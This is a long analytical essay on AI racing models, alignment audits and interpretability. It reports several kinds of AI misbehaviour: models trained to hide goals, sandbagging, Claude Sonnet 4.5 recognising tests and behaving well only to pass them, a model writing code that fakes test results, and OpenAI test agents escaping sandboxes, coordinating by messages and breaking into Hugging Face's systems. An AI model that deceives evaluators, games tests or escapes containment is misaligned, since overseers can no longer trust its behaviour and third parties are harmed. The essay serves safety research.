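The condition above compares two futures, and within each one the firms all do the same thing. A single firm can't choose between them, because its rival may keep racing when it slows down.

Suppose one firm has a large lead, is exactly on the threshold, and faces a rival that always races. If the leader paces, its own capability adds gα to its profit growth, while the rival's advance takes away the full β. This is worth 1 ÷ [r + β − gα] for as long as the rival stays behind. If the leader races, it gets 1 ÷ [r + λ − (α − β)], as before. Racing is at least as good when

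λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

This limit is (1 − g)β higher than the one for joint pacing, because when both firms slow down, each suffers less damage from the other's progress, a benefit that a firm slowing down alone doesn't get.

If α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, α − β is still 0.10. At g = 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.125, meaning that if both firms are following either strategy, neither gains by switching alone. Below that range only racing is an equilibrium, and above it only pacing is. At a hazard of 0.06, two firms could be stuck racing even though both would earn more if they both paced. If g then rose to 0.9, the range with two equilibria would be 0.01 to 0.025. A hazard of 0.06 would be above it, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

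With a constant hazard, sufficiently fast safety progress ends the race. But this assumes that a firm barely over the threshold is in as much danger as one far beyond it. When the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. In an invented example, the hazard is 0.01 times that distance, α and β are the same as before, and r is 0.15. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive.

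| Safety speed g | Effective hazard of racing | Range in which both strategies are equilibria | Strategies that can last | Chance of disaster in 20 years if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.05 to 0.125 | Racing | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.01 to 0.025 | Racing and pacing | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.0019 | 0.001 to 0.0025 | Racing and pacing | 2% |

Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 is a gain because it makes pacing possible, but raising it further does not rule out racing. As the threshold speeds up, racing firms pull away from it more slowly, so racing becomes safer about as fast as its advantage shrinks.

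The last column gives some support to the view that technical progress is enough. Even if firms keep racing, they face far less danger when safety advances quickly, and at g = 0.99 the danger is small. But at g = 0.9 and g = 0.99, the remaining danger comes from a race that both firms would be better off without.

### Which kind of safety progress helps

Interpretability could also improve safety without changing g, and some of those improvements have quite different effects.

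Interpretability could lower the hazard at every distance above the threshold, for instance if monitoring catches some dangerous models before they do harm. Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher hazard favours pacing, so a lower one favours racing. In the constant-hazard example with g = 0.5, two firms might be pacing at a hazard of 0.06, which they never face because they stay on the threshold. If better tools cut the hazard to 0.04, the firms can no longer sustain joint pacing from the threshold. They race, and their chance of disaster over ten years rises from zero to about 33 percent, so a partial technical success has made the world more dangerous. This case is extreme because it assumes that the firms know the hazard and that nothing else restrained them, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. Firms that wrongly believed the hazard had fallen to 0.04 would also race,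 but at the original hazard of 0.06.

A single breakthrough could also raise the threshold once without changing how fast it rises afterwards. The firms can then race without danger until they reach the threshold again. A breakthrough worth one year of full-speed development gives them two safe years at g = 0.5 and ten at g = 0.9. After that, they are back on the threshold with the same incentives as before. Much of the excitement about "solving" interpretability concerns a breakthrough of this kind, but the condition for lasting restraint depends on how quickly safety work keeps improving afterwards.

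Faster progress in safety also lets the field catch up from much further behind, provided that the firms expect that progress to continue. Firms that are too far above the threshold race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would cost them too much. With a constant hazard of 0.06 and the same profits as before, two level firms will wait for the threshold if they are less than about 0.45 units above it when g = 0.5, or less than about 4.3 units above it when g = 0.9.

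### Hidden capabilities

The firms in the basic model can always see each other's progress. Real companies work on an AI system for some time before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can see only what a firm has deployed.

A firm that secretly starts racing has time L before anyone notices, and by then it has a lead of L(1 − g). Even if its rival then races too, the firm keeps its lead, which continues to raise its profits until a disaster occurs. A longer detection delay therefore makes cheating more attractive.

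In the example with g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.06, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is about 1.4 years or less. If the hazard is below 0.05, no pure-strategy equilibrium sustains pacing at any delay. If the hazard is at least 0.125, the firms can pace at any delay, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile even when nobody is watching.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving an outside evaluator a permanent place there. In their mathematical model, this would shorten the delay without any advance in safety technology. Interpretability might help the evaluator understand an unreleased AI model, but only if the company first discloses that it exists.

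Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that information can also weaken restraint, since developers who know how close their rivals are may cut safety further. In their model, developers choose once and can't respond to what they later learn. In the newer model, information supports restraint because a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which gives the rival a reason not to start. The benefit of openness therefore depends on whether firms have time to react.

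### How much of the danger comes from competition

Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the size of the effects. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns numbers to a related model in which three companies race through a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Most of the inputs are assumptions. Several, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

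Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up, though it also means more months of exposure to the models that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. A company accepts the delay if this value exceeds a hurdle, which has three parts:

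Nr + κ(N − 1)π = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

The first part, r, is ordinary impatience, at 0.25 percent a month. The second arises because each of the N companies counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone. With three companies, this adds 0.5 percent. The third comes from the contest for commercial leadership, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan sets π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so a company one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning. The contest adds 7.5 percent, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent.

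In Gan's model, three racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Gan then removes the two causes of racing one at a time.

| What the companies respond to | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest, and only their own share of the danger | 50% | 75% |
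| Only their own share of the danger, with no contest for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| The contest, but with the full danger from their own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If each company first has to count the full danger from its own research, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other, since a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger finds every advantage of speed three times as attractive.

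When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap is smaller, and the contest accounts for 69 percent of it if he removes the contest first, 20 percent if he removes it second, and 44 percent on average. So the claim that competition for leadership is the main cause depends on a high estimate of the danger and on how Gan fits the model. He assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability and then sets κ to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever the other causes do not.

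The results on better safety technology are more directly relevant to the value of interpretability. Gan increases how much safety knowledge each month of research produces and lets the companies adjust their speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep their old speed | Risk after they adjust | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
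| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Doubled | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

The companies race faster as safety improves, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Technical progress therefore clearly reduces total risk here. But the chance of catastrophe is still 44 percent when safety research is twice as productive, compared with about 6 percent when all the companies follow the same rule and use the original technology.

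This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety progress encourages restraint. The results differ because firms in their model can choose a completely safe speed, which better technology raises. In Gan's model, every speed carries some danger, which companies weigh against profit, so they go faster when the danger falls. Which model is closer to reality depends partly on whether interpretability can show that an AI system is safe or can only make disaster less likely.

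A larger safety budget has a similar effect to more productive research. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk from racing would still be 54 percent. If only one company slows to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

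The common rule seems less practical given that companies would have to spend almost nothing on capability for nearly six years, while their computing power doubled every six months and grew almost 2,900-fold. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent, slightly higher than when the companies race but safety research is twice as productive. A government that could impose only a short delay might therefore do about as much good by doubling the productivity of safety research, if it could find a way to do so.

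Gan also describes an unusual remedy, in which every company publishes all of its capability research at once. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. In the model, they would slow down as much as under the common rule. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see the research.

### People playing a race for money

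The models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in a similar situation. The researchers recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players received 1 point each, and two Unsafe players received 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players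 shared the prize.

Winners who had chosen Unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the win, but losers faced no such risk. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

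Players could always see their own accumulated risk on the screen, the sort of information a perfect safety scan might provide, but they still often chose Unsafe. From the second round on, the average share of Unsafe choices was 64 percent in the group with a 10 percent maximum and 56 percent in the other two groups. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference.

The rules gave players good reason to take some risk. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round game, each expects 59 points. A player who switches to Unsafe for one round against such a rival wins outright and expects about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, so people who fully understood the danger could still find it worth accepting.

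Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent maximum, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The findings about rivalry come from a later exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence.

The clearest of these is that players tended to follow their rivals. In a simple regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In fuller versions, which let the effect vary with the player's own last choice and position, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe and was at an average position. The preregistered mixed-effects analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gives a ratio of only about 1.3, which falls just short of the usual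 standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were more inclined to take risks.

The effect in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead went with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In the other full version, which leaves out the player's first choice, the estimate was about 21 percent lower odds and not significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, a lead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe again in both versions. The experiment gives reasonable support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but little support to the idea that falling behind leads them to take risks.

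The experiment also had no disaster that would hurt everyone. An Unsafe player risked only their own winnings, which were small. A company that could destroy its own business along with everyone else's might be more careful than someone risking £2, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in all three groups, so the results can't show how much more safely people would have played without a rival.

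### Safety effort, governments and other harms

The two models most relevant to improving safety technology treat safety work as outside the firms' control. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do. Gan sets safety's share of computing power at 5 percent or imposes another share, so companies never choose it. But the leading AI companies do much of the interpretability research themselves. A company could raise g by spending more on this research, or lower it by moving its researchers to product work.

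Jensen and colleagues do let developers choose, and so do Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the second model, one company builds a general-purpose system and others adapt it for particular uses. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for the adapting firms alone, the final products can become less safe than with no standard. The original developer knows that the other firms must make up any shortfall in safety, so it cuts its own safety work. Suitable standards for both the original developer and the adapting firms can improve safety and leave all the firms better off. Publicly funded interpretability research might have the same effect as the weak standard if companies used it to replace their own work, although Laufer and colleagues do not model this case.

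Governments are also largely missing as players. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but mention this only in a footnote. Their players care about profit, while a government might accept a higher risk of disaster to avoid domination by a rival, much like a developer with high enmity in the 2016 model. Governments can also do things that firms can't, such as sabotaging a rival's datacentres or punishing companies that break an agreement. Sabotage might make a race more dangerous, while punishment could make pacing possible where firms would not sustain it alone. Firms might also be more cautious than the model assumes, since it counts only the profits they lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society.

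None of the models includes harm from systems that work as intended. A company that sells surveillance tools to a repressive government, or replaces most of its customers' employees, may earn more as the harm grows, so it has no reason of its own to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh do allow the safety threshold to stand for institutional preparedness as well as alignment research. If a safe level of capability requires both, the slower one determines how fast the threshold advances. Interpretability might let technical safety advance at 0.9 while laws and inspections advance at 0.5. The relevant g would then be 0.5. With α − β = 0.10, the firms would prefer pacing only if the hazard were at least 0.05, the same minimum as before the technical progress.

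## Experiments on finding hidden flaws and on people who read explanations

In the racing models, the results depend heavily on how fast safety work advances. One way to measure interpretability's contribution to that work is to plant a flaw in an AI model and see whether investigators who don't know what the flaw is can find it. Researchers call such an investigation an alignment audit.

### Four teams and one planted aim

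Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers gave a language model invented documents about biases in reward models, which supposedly included giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

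Four teams then looked for the flaw, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger test. The three successful teams could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. Sparse autoencoders helped expose the aim, but so did searches of the training data and prompts designed to trick the model into revealing it. The exercise shows that access to the weights and training data helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the same teams had both.

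In another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, outside (black-box) access was also not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Few human auditors are available, and those who have learned a model's secret can't audit it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, which can repeat the same investigation thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy and inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

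The way a flaw gets into a model might affect how easy it is to find, so the researchers made four versions for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour either by example, with 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, or by description, with 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to reveal it. The milder method used examples of good evasions, and the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

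The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them correct. The auditor tested each model 16 times with each tool, so every overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

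| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool dictates | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not examine the model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

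Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools. Two steered the model. The other three were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words), and a method for reading the model's unfinished predictions partway through its layers. With the milder secrecy training, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents, while success stayed at about 34 percent on those that had learned from conversations. With the stronger secrecy training, the tools made the agent slightly worse, by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 on the conversation models.

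The four groups are the same size, so these changes average out to roughly zero. But that average includes honesty steering, which made results much worse because it often made models output false confessions of misalignment. The other four internal tools must have averaged about 38 or 39 percent, against 35.5 percent for chat alone. That gain of about 3 points is small compared with the 16 to 22 points from the best black-box tools.

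The internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. One version of it had learned this behaviour from documents and had milder secrecy training. On that version, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models that included this version, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

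A different model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped expose this. A black-box tool made the model write messages as if it were the user. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Black-box tools also failed on the models whose flaws were hardest to find, those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench is therefore poor evidence for relying on either interpretability or black-box tests.

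Internal tools seem to work better when the auditor has a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A company could check an update this way, but if an aim develops gradually during the main training, there may be no earlier version without it to use for comparison.

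### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was already dissatisfied with some of these tools in 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activity inside a model readable. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt that activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be, or what a better score would let a developer do.

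The team had predicted that a probe built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but in practical tests this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they remained useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for.

The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and began organising its work around proxy tasks. These have measurable results, and researchers choose them so that success would be real evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. The team also prefers the simplest method that works, whether or not it counts as mechanistic interpretability.

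Its main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The true rate may be higher, since steering only partly suppressed the recognition, but this estimate is much more informative than zero.

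The researchers could do this without understanding most of the model. The case also shows why AuditBench may understate the value of internal tools. A helper that writes more varied prompts is good at finding a behaviour that appears in conversation, but is much less useful if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

Critics of the new strategy objected that scientists rarely make fundamental discoveries by working backwards from a practical use. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. One critic also feared that much of AI safety research no longer aimed at anything that could solve misalignment. Another researcher replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which could greatly reduce the risk without solving the whole problem. The DeepMind team did not want all ambitious work to stop. It thought near-complete reverse-engineering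 was still far out of reach, but it could not rule out success with more time and investment.

### Cammarata's three percentages

Cammarata's October 2026 essay somewhat encouraged the critics because it was based on months of studying what neurons did. Three percentages from this work have drawn most of the attention.

| Share | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, assessed in 2023 | Neurons that OpenAI's automated project could interpret, by its most generous measure |
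| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, assessed in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| Roughly 90% | Qwen3-32B, assessed in 2026 | Neuron "poles" with one main job, in preliminary audits |

The first two figures, which Hindustan Times reported, concern the same model, so the increase can't come from cleaner networks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and 1.7 percent of them is about 5,200. With a sample of 500, the margin of error on the 70 percent is about 4 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. Better tools probably explain part of it. But a neuron that the 2023 tools failed to interpret could have had one meaning all along, and a neuron that now seems to have one main meaning might still fail OpenAI's 2023 test.

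The third figure concerns a newer model from another company and measures something different. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata assesses each direction, or pole, separately. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles each have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Even those neurons may do two different jobs, one in each direction. Mowshowitz warned at the time that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures were not directly comparable.

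The result also depends on how weak a response has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts the weak responses may find several related meanings instead of one. He says the share changes with such choices and people should treat it as a rough guide. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activity, he put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97 percent.

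Nanda thinks the essay's standard for what counts as a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is partly about definitions, and more measurements of the same kind would not settle that part. A better test is whether people can use a description of a neuron to predict what it does.

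### The technical paper and the first checks

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its parts for each word. They first silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity each time the model ran. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of strong activity. However, an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare situations, and a hidden aim might matter only in those.

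The researchers then had AI agents study individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from the description, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

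These tests are much stronger than a judgement that a neuron looks clean, but random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1 passage in 100, and a judge is right 95 percent of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge picks 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 16 percent of its picks are right. A description can therefore score well against random text and still be too broad for an auditor who wants to know exactly when a neuron fires.

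Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

Other research supports parts of this account. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported in January, well before the essay, that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts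 related to the fact.

A test by a pseudonymous researcher was less encouraging. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep error from rising by more than the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Each neuron in a large model may be easier to understand, as Cammarata believes, but the model's work on a single token may take longer to read. The post has had no formal review, and it did not test what the neurons mean.

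All this evidence comes from models with public weights. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is unknown whether the methods work on the leading companies' private models, but considers it reasonable to expect at least some of them to transfer.

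### What one main meaning leaves out

A label usually describes the text that makes a neuron fire, which may not reveal what the neuron does next. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the model's prediction. It does so for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, so an auditor who relied on it would miss this simple contribution in both cases.

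Nanda's example of the pointed-object neuron and the socks raises the problem of combinations of neurons. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and most interesting behaviour probably involves more than two neurons. In the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, 320 neurons stayed active for each token in the parts they pruned at each layer, forming 51,040 pairs.

Researchers can trace which neurons influence one another, so they do not have to examine every pair. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, as each answer in a crossword narrows down the others. He thinks understanding the whole network may be easier than isolating the parts people care about most. He considers "deception" a useful first label, but thinks the parts that produce deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will see only by studying them. That is plausible, though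 he calls the strongest version of his hope highly speculative.

The neuron studies measure how readable a network is, while an audit measures whether someone who reads it discovers a flaw. AuditBench shows that the two can differ greatly. A useful next experiment would give the AuditBench agent neuron descriptions and compare its success rate with the 35.5 percent it achieved by chat alone and the 58 percent with the best black-box tool. This would also be the kind of proxy task that DeepMind's team wants.

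Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey is about whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The audits support this doubt, since internal tools helped with Sonnet 4.5, where behavioural tests had broken down, but not with the AuditBench models that were best at keeping their secrets.

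### Readers who have the explanation and miss the error

An accurate explanation is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. The researchers also varied how many facts about each apartment the model used.

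People who could see the workings of a model that used few facts were better at predicting its output, but the researchers did not find that these participants followed its advice more closely. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

The participants were members of the public estimating prices with a model that fits on one line, so the result does not carry over directly to specialists who audit a language model for errors. The experiments do show that we can't assume a model becomes safer to use because its users can see how it works. Researchers have to test whether those users can catch its errors.

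AI agents increasingly read the evidence in place of people, and Sheshadri and colleagues could check what their agent did with it. The agent often left a good tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did so. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

Summaries of test conversations distracted the agent. Agents that read them asked the suspect model only about a third as many questions of their own as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without them almost never raised. With the summaries, the agent found a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a model's strong concern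 for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

The agent sometimes missed a flaw despite having strong evidence of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries included direct descriptions of this, but agents mistook the behaviour for flattery.

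Human specialists make similar mistakes when they have the information they need but haven't thought of the right explanation. Cammarata had seen the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they might all have in common. In a newer language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

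The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who searches long enough for a common theme may find one that has nothing to do with how the network works. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues can help catch this mistake. If a description is plausible but wrong, activity simulated from it should not repair much of the damage from switching the neuron off. Auditors need similar checks on explanations of larger parts of a model, where plausible explanations are easier to invent and harder to test.

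### What planted flaws can show about future models

Three of the four teams in the Anthropic exercise succeeded. Even if all four had been equally likely to succeed, that result would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The exercise shows that people can sometimes find a hidden aim, but it doesn't establish how often they do, which a developer would need to know to interpret a search that finds nothing.

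AuditBench has many more runs, but 16 runs on one model mainly show how consistently the agent performs on that model. The benchmark has 14 distinct behaviours, and its main results use only one base model. The task is also easier than a real audit because the agent knows that a behaviour was planted and has ten guesses, whereas a company would need to know whether there was anything to find. Since all 56 models have a flaw, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that this might happen fairly often with some tools.

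How often tools find a planted flaw can depend heavily on how researchers planted it. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the best black-box tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs. A developer who tested the tool only on those models might expect it to miss about one flaw in seven. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, so they missed nearly four flaws in five. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble more, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

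Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while an aim that develops over a long training run may be spread more widely. But auditors will improve. Sheshadri and colleagues did not get everything they could from their tools, and they expect that stronger agents may make better use of the same evidence.

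Planted flaws are therefore better for showing that a tool is weak than for proving that it works well. If a competent auditor using a tool misses a fairly crude flaw, a developer has good reason not to trust that tool to find a subtler one. Even if the auditor finds the crude flaw, the developer still has to consider how a subtler one would differ.

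## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 and their causes

In 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations, although nobody had planted a flaw in the models or told them to attack those organisations. These incidents show how dangerous behaviour arises in practice, which experiments with planted flaws cannot do. But their causes are harder to separate because the incidents were not designed as experiments.

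Four things matter in each case: what the model was trying to do, how the developer had set up its environment, what people had ordered, and how long it took to tell those affected. Slow disclosure can let the harm spread or leave others unprepared for the next incident, though it doesn't start one. A tool that reliably detected bad aims would directly address only what the model was trying to do. Whether it would have prevented an incident also depends on whether anyone would have acted on the result.

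### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from the ExploitGym test and kept them in sandboxes, sealed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

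*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes in more or less ordinary language before it acts. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

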